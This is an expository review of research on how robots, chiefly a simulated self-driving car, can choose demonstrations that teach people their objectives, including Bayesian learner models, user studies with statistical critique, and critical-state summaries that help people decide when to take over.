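The same problem had come up in teaching people to classify pictures. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, taught online workers to tell butterflies from moths, among other tasks. They found that teaching methods can be brittle in practice if they assume a learner instantly discards every hypothesis inconsistent with the examples.

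### What the robot maximises

The learner in Huang and colleagues' method starts with a prior P(θ), which is how probable she considers each set of weights before seeing anything. The robot has true weights θ*, and in each environment it follows the trajectory that is best under them. It looks for environments E₁, …, Eₙ whose trajectories ξ₁, …, ξₙ will lead her to give θ* the highest possible probability:

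P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) = P(θ*) ∏ᵢ P(ξᵢ | θ*) / Σ_θ P(θ) ∏ᵢ P(ξᵢ | θ)

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator multiplies the prior for θ* by the probability of each trajectory under θ*, and the denominator sums the same product over every candidate. Summing over all possible weights is impossible, so Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 candidates at random and gave each the same prior.

*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) illustrates the search with a robot on a grid. The robot earns 10 points for reaching a dark-blue square and 1 for reaching a light-blue one, and loses 10 for entering a grey square. The learner doesn't know which blue square is worth more, or whether entering a grey square loses points. If the robot starts next to the dark-blue square, it steps onto it, and the learner finds out nothing about grey squares. The best starting point is beside the light-blue square. From there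 the robot leaves the nearby reward and goes around the grey squares to reach the dark-blue one, so the learner can infer that dark blue is worth more and that grey squares carry a penalty.

The remaining term is P(ξ | θ), the probability the learner would assign to a trajectory ξ if the robot had weights θ. For an exact learner, it is 1 if the trajectory is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues changed only this term to model people.

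### Allowing for small errors

Each candidate θ has its own trajectory, the one the robot would have followed if θ had been its true weights. Huang and colleagues assume that the learner compares this trajectory with the one she saw, and they write d for the distance between the two. They consider two ways d could affect her belief.

In the threshold model, she rules a candidate out only if d is greater than some value τ. All the candidates that remain are equally probable. In the decay model, she never rules anything out, but a candidate becomes less probable the further its trajectory is from the one she saw:

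P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λd)

With a larger λ, she draws stronger conclusions from the same difference. If d measures lost reward, the exact learner is a threshold learner with τ = 0.

The merging car makes the difference concrete. Merging ahead costs it 3*a* and merging behind costs *a* + 2, where *a* is the weight on closeness. Suppose the learner considers four values of *a* equally likely, and then sees the car merge ahead. If *a* is 0.5 or 0.9, merging ahead is the best choice and loses nothing. If *a* is 1.1, it costs 3.3 where merging behind would have cost 3.1, so it loses 0.2. If *a* is 2, it costs 6 instead of 4 and loses 2. Taking these losses as d gives the following beliefs:

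| Candidate | Reward lost by merging ahead | Exact learner | Threshold, τ = 0.5 | Decay, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| *a* = 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| *a* = 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| *a* = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The exact learner rules out 1.1 as firmly as 2, even though a car with *a* = 1.1 would have only slightly preferred to drop behind. The other two learners keep 1.1 as a serious possibility, which seems closer to how a passenger would reason.

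A later model, from *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), combines features of both. It counts every candidate consistent with a demonstration equally, and counts inconsistent ones gradually less the farther they are from the boundary of the consistent region. It measures this distance between sets of weights, while Huang and colleagues compare trajectories.

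### Three measures of distance

It isn't obvious which differences between trajectories people overlook, so Huang and colleagues tried three measures.

The reward distance is the one used in the table. It is the reward that the observed trajectory loses, under the candidate's own weights, compared with the candidate's best trajectory:

d = θ · φ(ξ_θ) − θ · φ(ξ)

where ξ_θ is the candidate's best trajectory and ξ the observed one. It suits a learner who has trouble judging which of two trajectories scores better.

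The Euclidean distance ignores reward and measures how far apart the two cars would be on the road, averaged over the T moments of the drive:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖s_θ,ₜ − sₜ‖

It suits a learner who has trouble telling similar-looking paths apart. The formula requires trajectories of equal length, so a robot whose trajectories vary in length would first have to align them in time.

The strategy distance is coarser. It is 0 if both trajectories use the same kind of manoeuvre, such as merging ahead, and infinite if they don't. A learner using this distance treats all merges ahead as the same, however close the car comes to the other vehicle. Since the distance can only be 0 or infinite, the threshold and decay models give identical results, so there are five different models in all.

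These measures can give very different results. For the car with *a* = 1.1, merging ahead and merging behind earn nearly the same reward, so the reward distance is small. But the Euclidean distance is large because the two merges leave the car on opposite sides of another vehicle, which is obvious to anyone watching. The opposite can happen when a car passes very close to another vehicle. A passenger might barely notice an extra half metre of room, yet it could change the reward a lot if the car's objective heavily penalizes closeness.

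### The same formula as a noisy demonstrator

The decay model with the reward distance turns out to be a well-known IRL method. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS records. Drivers do not always take the best route, so the method has to allow for imperfect demonstrations. It gives every possible path a probability that grows exponentially with its reward,

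P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all the distributions that match the average features of the observed driving, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no further preferences between paths.

To get from this to the decay model, one multiplies the reward by λ and then subtracts the best reward available under θ:

exp(λ θ · φ(ξ)) ∝ exp(λ [θ · φ(ξ) − θ · φ(ξ_θ)]) = exp(−λd)

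The subtraction multiplies the probability of every trajectory under θ by the same factor, so it has no effect once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner reasons correctly about them, whereas in Huang and colleagues' setting the robot demonstrates without mistakes and the learner's judgement is imprecise. The exponential form is still common in the original setting, where a robot learns from people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses it to model human demonstrations.

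The equivalence depends on scaling the probabilities. Huang and colleagues left scaling out of their experiments after finding that it changed the results very little. Scaling matters somewhat for the merging car, which has only two options. With it, the four candidates get probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06, so the learner considers 0.5 more likely than 0.9. The two options are almost equally good for a noisy driver with *a* = 0.9, who would often drop behind by mistake. Seeing the car merge ahead is therefore weaker evidence for 0.9.

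Ziebart and colleagues also assign probabilities to whole paths rather than to one action at a time, because action-by-action probabilities can favor one of several equally good routes. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the third route 50% and the other two 25% each. Huang and colleagues use whole trajectories throughout.

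### Picking demonstrations one at a time

The robot can choose from 21,216 simulated highway environments, too many to try every combination, so it chooses greedily. At each step, it adds the environment that would most raise the learner's probability for θ*, then updates its estimate of what she believes. It stops after ten demonstrations, or earlier if no further demonstration would help.

Suppose the merging car's true value is *a* = 0.9 and it can show any of three merges. Merging behind has a closeness of 1 in all three. The last two columns list which of the four candidates each learner would rule out after seeing only that merge.

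| Merge | Closeness if ahead | Delay if behind | What the car does | Exact learner rules out | Threshold learner (τ = 0.5) rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 3 | 2 | Merges ahead | 1.1 and 2 | 2 |
| Tight gap | 5 | 3 | Merges behind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tight gap, longer delay | 5 | 3.8 | Merges ahead | 1.1 and 2 | 1.1 and 2 |

For the threshold learner, the car would first show the merge with the longer delay, which leaves two candidates, and then the tight gap, which leaves only 0.9. A car that assumed an exact learner would have no reason to prefer the longer delay to the original gap, so it might show the original gap and then the tight gap. It would calculate that the learner had narrowed the candidates to 0.9, but a threshold learner would still be undecided between 0.9 and 1.1.

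Choosing greedily can miss the best set of demonstrations, because the best first demonstration may not belong to that set. For threshold learners the loss is limited, because the number of candidates they have ruled out is a submodular function of the demonstrations, meaning that a demonstration never rules out more candidates later in a lesson than it would have earlier. For example, the original gap rules out *a* = 2 if the threshold learner sees it first, but nothing if she has already seen the merge with the longer delay. The number also never falls, because she doesn't bring back candidates she has ruled out. A 1978 theorem guarantees that, for any function with these two properties, a greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. Cakmak and Lopes had used the same argument for exact learners.

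In 2017, Huang and colleagues stated the diminishing-returns property in terms of the learner's probabilities, but Huang later restated it in terms of the number of candidates eliminated. The probability of the true weights doesn't have diminishing returns. With four candidates, it rises from ¼ to ⅓ to ½ to 1 as the learner rules out the wrong ones, so each elimination adds more than the last. A greedy step that maximises one quantity also maximises the other, but the guarantee applies only to the number of eliminations. If the best ten demonstrations would rule out all 999 wrong candidates out of 1,000, ten greedy ones are guaranteed to rule out at least 632. That could leave the true weights with a probability of only 1 in 368, although the greedy demonstrations may do far better than the guarantee.

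Huang and colleagues claim near-optimality only for the threshold models with a uniform prior. A similar argument works for the decay models if one omits the scaling, as they did. Each demonstration then multiplies a wrong candidate's weight by a fixed factor of at most 1, while the true candidate keeps its full weight because its distance is always 0. The total weight removed from the wrong candidates is therefore also submodular. Singla and colleagues had already used this approach to teach image classification to learners who never fully rule out a hypothesis.

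### Choosing τ and λ without data from people

Huang and colleagues had no measurements of how precisely people judge a car's trajectory, so they set τ and λ by reasoning about how a plausible learner would behave. With a very large τ, the robot's demonstrations would rule out almost no objectives and nobody could learn from them, while with a very small τ, one or two demonstrations would be enough to identify the objective, which is implausible for a person. The same reasoning applies to λ, with large and small swapped.

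They therefore tried 11 values for each model, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept those for which the learner's probability for θ* rose by at least 0.1 between the first and last demonstrations. Of these, they chose the value that led the robot to show the largest number of different demonstrations.

This gives each model a fair chance to produce a lesson of reasonable length, but it also assumes that people need several demonstrations. A model that did badly with real people might therefore have the right form but the wrong value of τ or λ.

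### Lessons for simulated learners

Before testing people, Huang and colleagues checked how much it matters if the robot has the wrong model of its learner. Their simulated car drives in the middle of three lanes, with one other car nearby, and either merges to the right or continues forward. In two-thirds of the environments, it can do this without interacting with the other car. In the rest, it merges ahead of or behind another car, follows or passes a slower one, or responds to a tailgater by speeding up or changing lanes.

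The car's objective has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. Huang and colleagues chose weights for a car that is "not overly cautious" about other vehicles. In advance, they calculated the best trajectory for every candidate objective in every environment, about 21 million in total. After that, choosing a lesson took less than a minute.

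They produced seven lessons: one for each of the five inexact models, one for the exact learner, and one made of random environments. They then gave every lesson to six simulated learners, one for each model, and calculated the probability each learner then assigned to the true weights.

Each learner did best with the lesson designed for it, though the exact learner did equally well with all seven lessons, including the random one. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the exact model doesn't describe people, who presumably learn more from some demonstrations than from others. The random lesson taught the inexact learners very little. The lessons designed for the two Euclidean models were the most robust, working well for many of the other learners too. This robustness is useful for a robot that doesn't know how its passenger reasons. The Euclidean threshold model later did best with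 real people as well.

In her thesis, Huang also varied how readily the learners drew conclusions. When she doubled τ or halved λ, so that learners ruled out less than the robot expected, all the lessons failed and the probability of the true weights stayed close to zero. When she halved τ or doubled λ, learners did well with any lesson designed for a reward or Euclidean model. A robot that has to guess should therefore probably assume that its learner is harder to convince than she seems, although this makes the lesson longer. The result also casts some doubt on how Huang and colleagues set τ and λ, since they tried values ten times apart and a twofold error was enough to make a lesson fail.

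However, these results may overstate the failures. The score counts only the probability of the exact true weights, one candidate among 1,000. A learner who had narrowed the candidates to 50 very similar cars would score only 0.02, but she might predict the real car well on almost any road. Singla and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on classification by weighting each wrong hypothesis by the number of mistakes it would cause. A robot teaching its objective could similarly give priority to ruling out the candidates that would lead to the worst predictions.

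### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the learner knows which features the car's objective includes. Huang tested this assumption by giving the simulated learners only four of the five features, leaving out either acceleration or turning. Teaching became much less effective, especially for exact learners. In half of the chosen environments, the car's path was no longer the best one under the correct weights for the remaining four features, so exact learners ruled out the right answer. In the reverse case, where learners considered a feature that the objective didn't include, teaching worked as well as before. But Huang counted an answer as correct whatever weight the learner gave to the extra feature, so a learner could pass while wrongly believing that the car's objective penalizes turning.

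The robot must also behave optimally under its objective, so it cannot exaggerate to make a point, as a legible arm does.

People exaggerate when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, work from 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues modelled a teacher who chooses a trajectory based on what an observer would infer from it, much as Huang and colleagues' robot chooses environments. They then asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. People just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to someone else walked over several safe colours when plain tiles were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between them. A standard IRL algorithm learned more from these demonstrations than from the efficient ones.

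A self-driving car that taught in this way might need fewer demonstrations, but its passenger would see driving that she would never experience on a real journey. She would have to work out which parts were only meant to teach her. With optimal demonstrations, she can assume that the car really drives the way she sees.

The objective must also stay the same throughout the lesson, because the formula multiplies together the evidence from all the demonstrations. If a car drove more aggressively when it was late, a learner who combined its late and punctual trips might find no single set of weights that explained both. Huang suggests that passengers might one day turn a knob to make a car more efficient or more defensive. The method could then show them what each setting means, but each would need its own lesson.

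Finally, the learner in this model treats the demonstrations as if she had come across them by chance. Zhu and colleagues note most work on machine teaching makes this assumption. A passenger who knows the car chose its examples could infer more from them. If the car shows her one merge where it only just goes ahead and another where it only just drops behind, she might guess it picked them because its trade-off lies between the two.

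## What people learned from a simulated car's demonstrations (2017–2019)

Huang and colleagues tried their lessons on people as well as on simulated learners. In one main experiment and two follow-ups, they recruited 287 people online, showed each a lesson about the same simulated car, and tested whether they could then recognise its driving. The results gave some support to the idea that a robot should allow for people's inexact inference. People also made a mistake that none of the learner models had predicted.

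### A highway with one other vehicle

The researchers used the same highway environments as with the simulated learners. These differ mainly in what the one other vehicle does. It starts at one of 16 distances, half ahead of the car and half behind, in one of three lanes and at one of 13 speeds. It then either holds that speed or changes to one of four others over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 possibilities. With the car's two goals, merging right and continuing forward, there are 2 × 16 × 3 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 environments.

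Huang and colleagues sorted the environments into four classes, each with two kinds of trajectory, which they call strategies. The counts come from Huang's thesis.

| Class | Environments | Situation | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | The car wants to merge right, and the other vehicle is in the right lane | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | The car wants to go forward, and the other vehicle is in front of it | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
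| Tailgating | 1,768 | The car wants to go forward, and the other vehicle is behind it | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other | 14,144 | The other vehicle is not in the way | Merge right or drive forward, depending on the goal |

The car's true weights were −64 for closeness to the other vehicle, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for departing from its initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from its goal. The researchers scaled every feature except closeness to a common range from 0 to 1, so the closeness weight can't be compared directly with the others. Closeness is highest at the other vehicle's position and falls off smoothly, more slowly along that vehicle's direction of travel than to its sides, so driving ten metres behind it is penalised more than driving ten metres to one side.

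The simulated road was very simple. The other vehicle followed a set course whatever the car did, so participants never saw two drivers react to each other. Every participant also learned about the same, fairly assertive car, so the study doesn't show whether lessons about a timid car would have gone better or worse.

### Picking the car's driving out of four

Participants watched the demonstrations one at a time, in the order the algorithm had selected them. The test that followed had six new environments, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. For each environment, participants saw four trajectories, two for each strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated how closely each trajectory matched that style, from 1 to 7.

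The researchers used this test because they couldn't ask people to write down the weights or to drive as the car would, since it is harder to drive like someone else than like oneself. They chose test environments that allowed many different trajectories, and made sure the three wrong answers scored clearly worse than the right one under the car's true objective. Otherwise, participants might have had to choose between paths that looked almost the same.

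Participants gained points equal to their confidence rating for a right answer and lost the same number for a wrong one. This confidence score combines what people knew with how sure they felt. Someone who guessed at random and always rated their confidence 4 would average −2, because three in four guesses would be wrong. Someone who always knew which strategy the car would use, but guessed between its two versions, would be right half the time and average 0.

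The researchers' chart of group averages runs only from −2.5 to 1.5. If people's confidence were always 4, even an average of 1.5 would mean they answered correctly only about 69% of the time, so none of the lessons made people expert at predicting the car.

### Comparing the learner models

The main experiment compared six lessons, one for each of the five inexact learner models and one for the exact learner. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw only one lesson, because a second lesson about the same car would have built on the first. At the end, the researchers asked participants what the car's two possible goals had been. They dropped the 30 people who answered incorrectly, which left 161, or about 27 per lesson.

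The lesson designed for the Euclidean threshold learner, a model that rules out only objectives that would have led to a visibly different path, did best. People who saw it scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact learner's lesson (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues had predicted that allowing for inexact inference would help, and they take this result as support. But they had not predicted which model would help, and the lessons for most of the inexact models did not do much better than the exact learner's.

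That weakens the result, because each of the five inexact models had a chance to beat the exact model by luck. A strict correction multiplies the p-value by five, giving 0.125, which is no longer significant. But there was already a reason to choose a Euclidean model, since lessons designed for Euclidean learners had been the most robust with simulated learners.

The exact learner's lesson was also at a disadvantage because its single demonstration could show at most one of the six strategies in the test. Huang and colleagues found no correlation between the number of demonstrations in a lesson and people's performance (r = 0.03), and they conclude that the quality of the demonstrations matters more than the quantity. But they compared only a handful of lessons, with between one and eight demonstrations each, and these differed in content as well as length, so adding a well-chosen demonstration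 to a lesson might still help.

Among the inexact models, the Euclidean distance did best and the reward distance worst, but the overall effect of the distance measure was only marginal (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people fail to rule out a wrong objective when it would have produced a path that looks similar to the one they saw, whether or not that path would have scored well under it. They also suggest that the strategy distance did worse than the Euclidean one because merging close behind another vehicle seems quite different to a passenger from keeping well clear of it.

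The threshold models, which ruled objectives out completely, did very slightly better than the models that only made objectives less probable, possibly because it is easier to keep track of what is still possible than of a whole set of probabilities. The difference was not significant.

The second number in the brackets of the printed statistic, 163, is too high. It should be roughly the number of people minus the number of groups, but the study kept only 161 people, some of whom had seen the exact learner's lesson. One harmless explanation would be that the researchers counted the strategy-distance group twice, since the threshold and decay models are the same for that distance.

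### Compared with ordinary driving

To test whether choosing demonstrations is worth the trouble, Huang and colleagues ran a follow-up in which people watched the car in environments picked at random. Beating the exact learner's lesson doesn't settle this, because a passenger who gets no lesson still sees the car drive. The team recruited 33 people and kept 28.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the random lesson eight demonstrations, as many as the longest of the other lessons, because on average fewer than three of the eight would involve any interaction with the other vehicle. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky set, they drew 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much the exact learner would learn from each, and used the middle one.

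People who saw the best model's lesson scored higher than those who saw the random one, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). People who saw the exact learner's lesson seem to have scored lower than those who saw the random one. A robot that chooses its demonstrations for the wrong kind of learner may therefore teach people less than one that picks them at random.

The random lesson is a weak baseline, though, because all 28 people saw the same eight environments, so the result depends heavily on that one sequence. Ranking the sequences by what the exact learner would learn did little to guard against this, because in the simulations that learner had done equally well with every lesson, including a random one. Giving each participant a new random sequence would have been closer to what passengers experience.

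### "It always does that"

Huang and colleagues found that people tended to do well on a test question if the lesson had included the strategy the car used in that question. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge ahead, but never behind, tended to think it would always merge ahead.

A learner who had worked out the car's objective would not make this mistake. In the invented merging example, they would still expect the car to drop behind if the gap were tight enough, even after seeing it merge ahead. The participants seem to have learned what the car did in that kind of situation, but not the trade-off that made it do so.

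To measure the pattern, the researchers counted the "helpful" demonstrations for each test question. If the lesson showed the right strategy at least once, the count is the number of times it did so. If it showed only the opposite strategy, the count is minus the number of times it showed that strategy. For example, after a lesson with three merges ahead and none behind, the count is 3 for the question where the car merges ahead and −3 for the one where it merges behind.

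The count correlated with the confidence score at r = 0.83, which is very high for a study of this kind, partly because the researchers correlated group averages. Each point is the average score on one test question among everyone who saw a particular lesson, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The reported p-value, 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, is consistent with 42 such points, presumably six questions for each of seven lessons. This p-value is probably too small, since the same people supplied all six averages for a lesson, and the researchers devised the count after seeing how those people had done.

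The confidence score could also exaggerate the harm done by one-sided demonstrations. Someone who has seen the car merge ahead three times will probably be confident when she wrongly predicts that it will do so again, and she loses more points than someone who has seen no merges and knows she is guessing. The average scores don't separate the effect of extra mistakes from the effect of extra confidence.

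Huang and colleagues had already combined coverage, meaning at least one demonstration of each strategy, with a model of inexact inference in their 2016 workshop abstract. The 2017 finding that coverage is needed raises doubts about the assumption behind all their learner models, that people use demonstrations to infer an objective. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) proposes imitation as another plausible account of what people do, and later experiments compared the two.

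### Adding coverage to the lesson

Huang and colleagues changed what the robot maximises by adding a term for coverage:

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν Σ_c 1[some ξᵢ uses strategy c]

The first part is, as before, the probability the learner gives to the true weights. The sum counts how many of the eight strategies appear at least once in the lesson. The multiplier ν is 0 while another demonstration would noticeably raise the learner's probability, and becomes 1 once the gain falls below a small value ε.

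This makes the selection a two-stage process. The robot first picks the demonstrations that teach the most according to its model of the learner. When those run out, it adds the strategies it hasn't shown yet, because each is worth a full point, more than any remaining gain in probability. At this stage, it uses the learner model only to choose an environment for each missing strategy. For instance, if the lesson has no example of merging behind another car, it looks for the one that would teach the learner the most about the robot's weights.

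To test whether coverage was enough by itself, the researchers made two new lessons. One added coverage to the best model's lesson. The other used no learner model, just one randomly chosen environment for each of the eight strategies. The researchers recruited 63 people for these lessons, kept 53, and compared their scores with those from the earlier rounds. The following table gives the four pairwise comparisons of lessons that they report across all the experiments.

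| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best model against exact learner | 0.025 |
| Best model against random environments | 0.23 |
| Best model with coverage against random environments | 0.049 |
| Random environments with coverage against random environments | 0.159 |

In this last part of the study, the lesson that combined the best learner model with coverage did best of the four, and it was the only one to do significantly better than random environments. Because neither the learner model nor coverage was enough on its own, Huang and colleagues conclude that both are needed.

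The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The result for the combined lesson is barely significant, and the researchers say that it holds "modulo compensating for multiple hypotheses". With four comparisons, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four meets it. The results also do not establish that the learner model matters. One coverage lesson did significantly better than the random lesson (p = 0.049) and the other did not (p = 0.159), but the researchers do not report a direct comparison of the two coverage lessons, which is needed to test whether the model made a difference.

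The evidence for coverage itself has a different problem, which is that the reported statistics do not match. Huang and colleagues combined the data from all four lessons and report a marginal benefit, F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07. But an F of 1.82 with 107 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18, which is not even marginal. The 107 looks right, since it fits the 81 people in the random and coverage groups plus about 30 who had seen the best model's lesson. The most likely error is that the researchers reported a t statistic as F. In a comparison like this one, F is the square of t, and a t of 1.82 does give a p-value of .07, so the corresponding F would be about 3.3.

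Huang's thesis, which covers the work in both the conference paper and the 2019 journal article, repeats the mismatched F and p-value, so it doesn't show which is wrong. The experiment gives weak support for coverage if the p-value is right, and hardly any if the F is right. In the second case, the main evidence for coverage is the correlation that first suggested it.

The experiment was also not fully randomised, because the people who saw the random lesson and the coverage lessons joined in later rounds of recruitment. Their average ages were 33 and 34, compared with 37 in the main experiment. Differences between the groups could explain part of a small gap in scores.

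Finally, the test suited the coverage lessons well because it gave equal weight to each of the six strategies. A real car might merge ahead nine times out of ten. A passenger who thought it always did so would seldom be wrong, and she would score well on a test that matched the car's everyday driving. Coverage matters more if the rare case is important, as it may be when the car suddenly brakes to drop behind. A robot could also find her mistake by asking her to predict a merge, and then correct her answer. Narayan describes teaching that adds such tests and feedback to the demonstrations.

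### Why people might need to see every strategy

The longer version that Huang and colleagues published in 2019 adds a new model of how people learn and an analysis of what happens when the robot's model of its learner is wrong. Huang's thesis gives the details of both.

In the same analysis, Huang simulated learners who ignored the car's acceleration, and the lesson for the Euclidean threshold model was the most effective, as it had been with people. She takes this as a hint that the participants overlooked acceleration too. They were watching a video, where hard braking is much less obvious than in a realistic driving simulator. This is weak evidence, since people could have learned best from that lesson for other reasons. Some later researchers avoided the problem by telling participants what the features were, as in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement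 Learning* (2022), where people had to infer only the weights.

People assumed that the car always used the strategy they had seen, which overlooking a feature doesn't obviously explain. Huang offers several explanations. People may learn the car's policy directly, remembering what it did and expecting it to do the same again. They may infer complicated objectives that differ between kinds of environment, so that what they learn about merging doesn't help them much with tailgating. Or they may predict in two steps, first deciding which strategy the car will use and then picking the most likely trajectory within it. In that case, they would need an example of each strategy to get the first step right, and any sense of the car's trade-offs would help only with the second.

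Huang developed the first explanation into a model. The learner compares a new environment with the ones she has watched, and she expects a trajectory only if the car has used the same strategy in the same class of environment. Among trajectories that pass this test, she is supposed to prefer those closest to what she saw. (The thesis sets the similarity of two such trajectories equal to the distance between them, which would favour the least similar ones. This may be a slip in the text.)

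A hybrid model combines this memory with inference about the objective. It calculates how likely a trajectory is under each and keeps the lower value, so the learner expects a trajectory only if both make it likely. Suppose she has watched the car merge ahead three times and now sees a very tight gap. She could infer from the car's objective that it will probably drop behind. But she has never seen it do so, so the trajectory's value under memory is zero, and the hybrid model predicts that she won't expect it.

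Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings from the user studies, averaged across participants who had seen the same lesson. The five models based only on inference had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with the ratings, and the model based only on memory had a correlation of 0.40. Correlations for the hybrid versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.61. Huang concludes that participants relied on both inference and memory.

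The best hybrid still leaves more than 60% of the variation in those averages unexplained. The test also favored it, because Huang added the memory component after seeing that people needed coverage, then tested it on ratings from the same studies. Hand-written rules sorted environments into classes and trajectories into strategies, although Huang suggests that a clustering algorithm could do this. A stricter test would use the hybrid model to choose a new lesson, then check whether people who watched it predicted the car better than people who watched the coverage lesson.

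## Showing the decisive moments, and asking how people generalise (2018–2025)

Teaching people a robot's objective takes a lot of preparation, from listing the features to guessing how a passenger will reason. In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed a simpler approach for robots whose behaviour comes from a neural network, which is to show people what the robot does in the few situations where its choice of action matters most. The method doesn't model how people learn, and viewers don't have to work out what the robot is maximising.

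On an empty highway, a car can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without much consequence. But if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call this a critical state, because the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. A passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which critical states it can't handle, but seeing the car in a handful of them might tell her.

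### Measuring how much a choice matters

The calculation uses action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. Many training methods estimate these values anyway. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one,

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the designer picks.

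An alternative definition of a critical state needs only the policy π. Some policies choose actions at random, with a certain probability for each, and the entropy H(π(·|s)) measures how evenly π spreads probability across the actions in state s. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the robot always takes the same one. A state s is critical if H(π(·|s)) < t.

Low entropy is a useful sign only if the policy acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even when others are just as good, so every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, which makes a policy random except where acting randomly would lose a lot of reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable than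 entropy, because a policy can earn the bonus through quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at a limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing how the car turns.

In the same year, *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed a similar method that compares the best action with the worst. The invented example below shows how the three measures differ. A car can brake, hold its speed, accelerate, steer left or steer right, and it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/10).

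| Situation | Values of the five actions | Entropy | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lorry alongside on the left | 10, 10, 10, −90, 10 | 1.39 | 20 | 100 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 10, −90, −90, −90, −90 | 0.00 | 80 | 100 |

All three measures rank the empty road last. Comparing the best action with the worst gives the lorry and the braking vehicle the same importance, although next to the lorry the car only has to avoid one obvious mistake. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the robot would never consider the worst of them. The measure that uses the average has a milder form of this problem, because adding bad actions to the list makes a state look more critical.

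A car in traffic may meet almost the same critical state hundreds of times, so a list of the most critical states could be very repetitive. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest gap between the best and average action values. They then sorted those 1,000 states into ten groups with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, and showed people the most critical state from each group. They measured similarity by the activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network. This measure may not always match what a person would consider similar.

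### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues wanted people to be able to find three kinds of fault. The robot might take the wrong action in a critical state. It might treat an ordinary state as critical (a false positive), as when a car brakes urgently although the vehicle ahead is far away. Or it might treat a critical state as ordinary (a false negative), as when a car has not learned that stopping at a red light matters. Someone who notices a fault can refuse to use the robot, or use it but take over in the situations it seems not to have learned to handle.

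The researchers first tested how people respond to each fault, using the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Moving the right way is critical when the ball has almost reached the paddle, and hardly matters when the ball is travelling away. The researchers recruited 72 people online and divided them among six conditions. In five of these, people saw sets of critical states put together by hand. One set was correct, one had a critical state missing, one included a state that clearly wasn't critical, one included a more debatable state, and one showed the paddle moving the wrong way. In the sixth, people learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

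Showing a wrong action had a large effect on people's opinion of the policy. Those who saw the paddle move the wrong way trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help than those who saw the correct set did (p < 0.0001 for each). False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower these ratings. People who saw them said somewhat more often that they would take over, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

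People probably had trouble with false negatives because they had to notice that something was missing from a short list, then decide whether the robot had failed to learn it or the list had no room for it. More worrying for the method, almost half the people who saw the correct set still said they would take over in critical states very similar to the ones they had just watched the policy handle. But the study had only about 12 people per condition, so it could have missed moderate effects.

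The driving study used two policies for a simulated car that could only steer, on a highway with slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained one failed in a few simple situations that the other had learned to handle. Huang and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups of 20. To learn about both policies, one group watched ten critical states, another watched randomly selected states, and the third watched one minute of continuous driving. Participants then looked at nine new situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take over.

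Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also tended to favour the better policy, but not significantly. Whether a participant takes over probably matters more than their trust rating, though the takeovers in this study were hypothetical.

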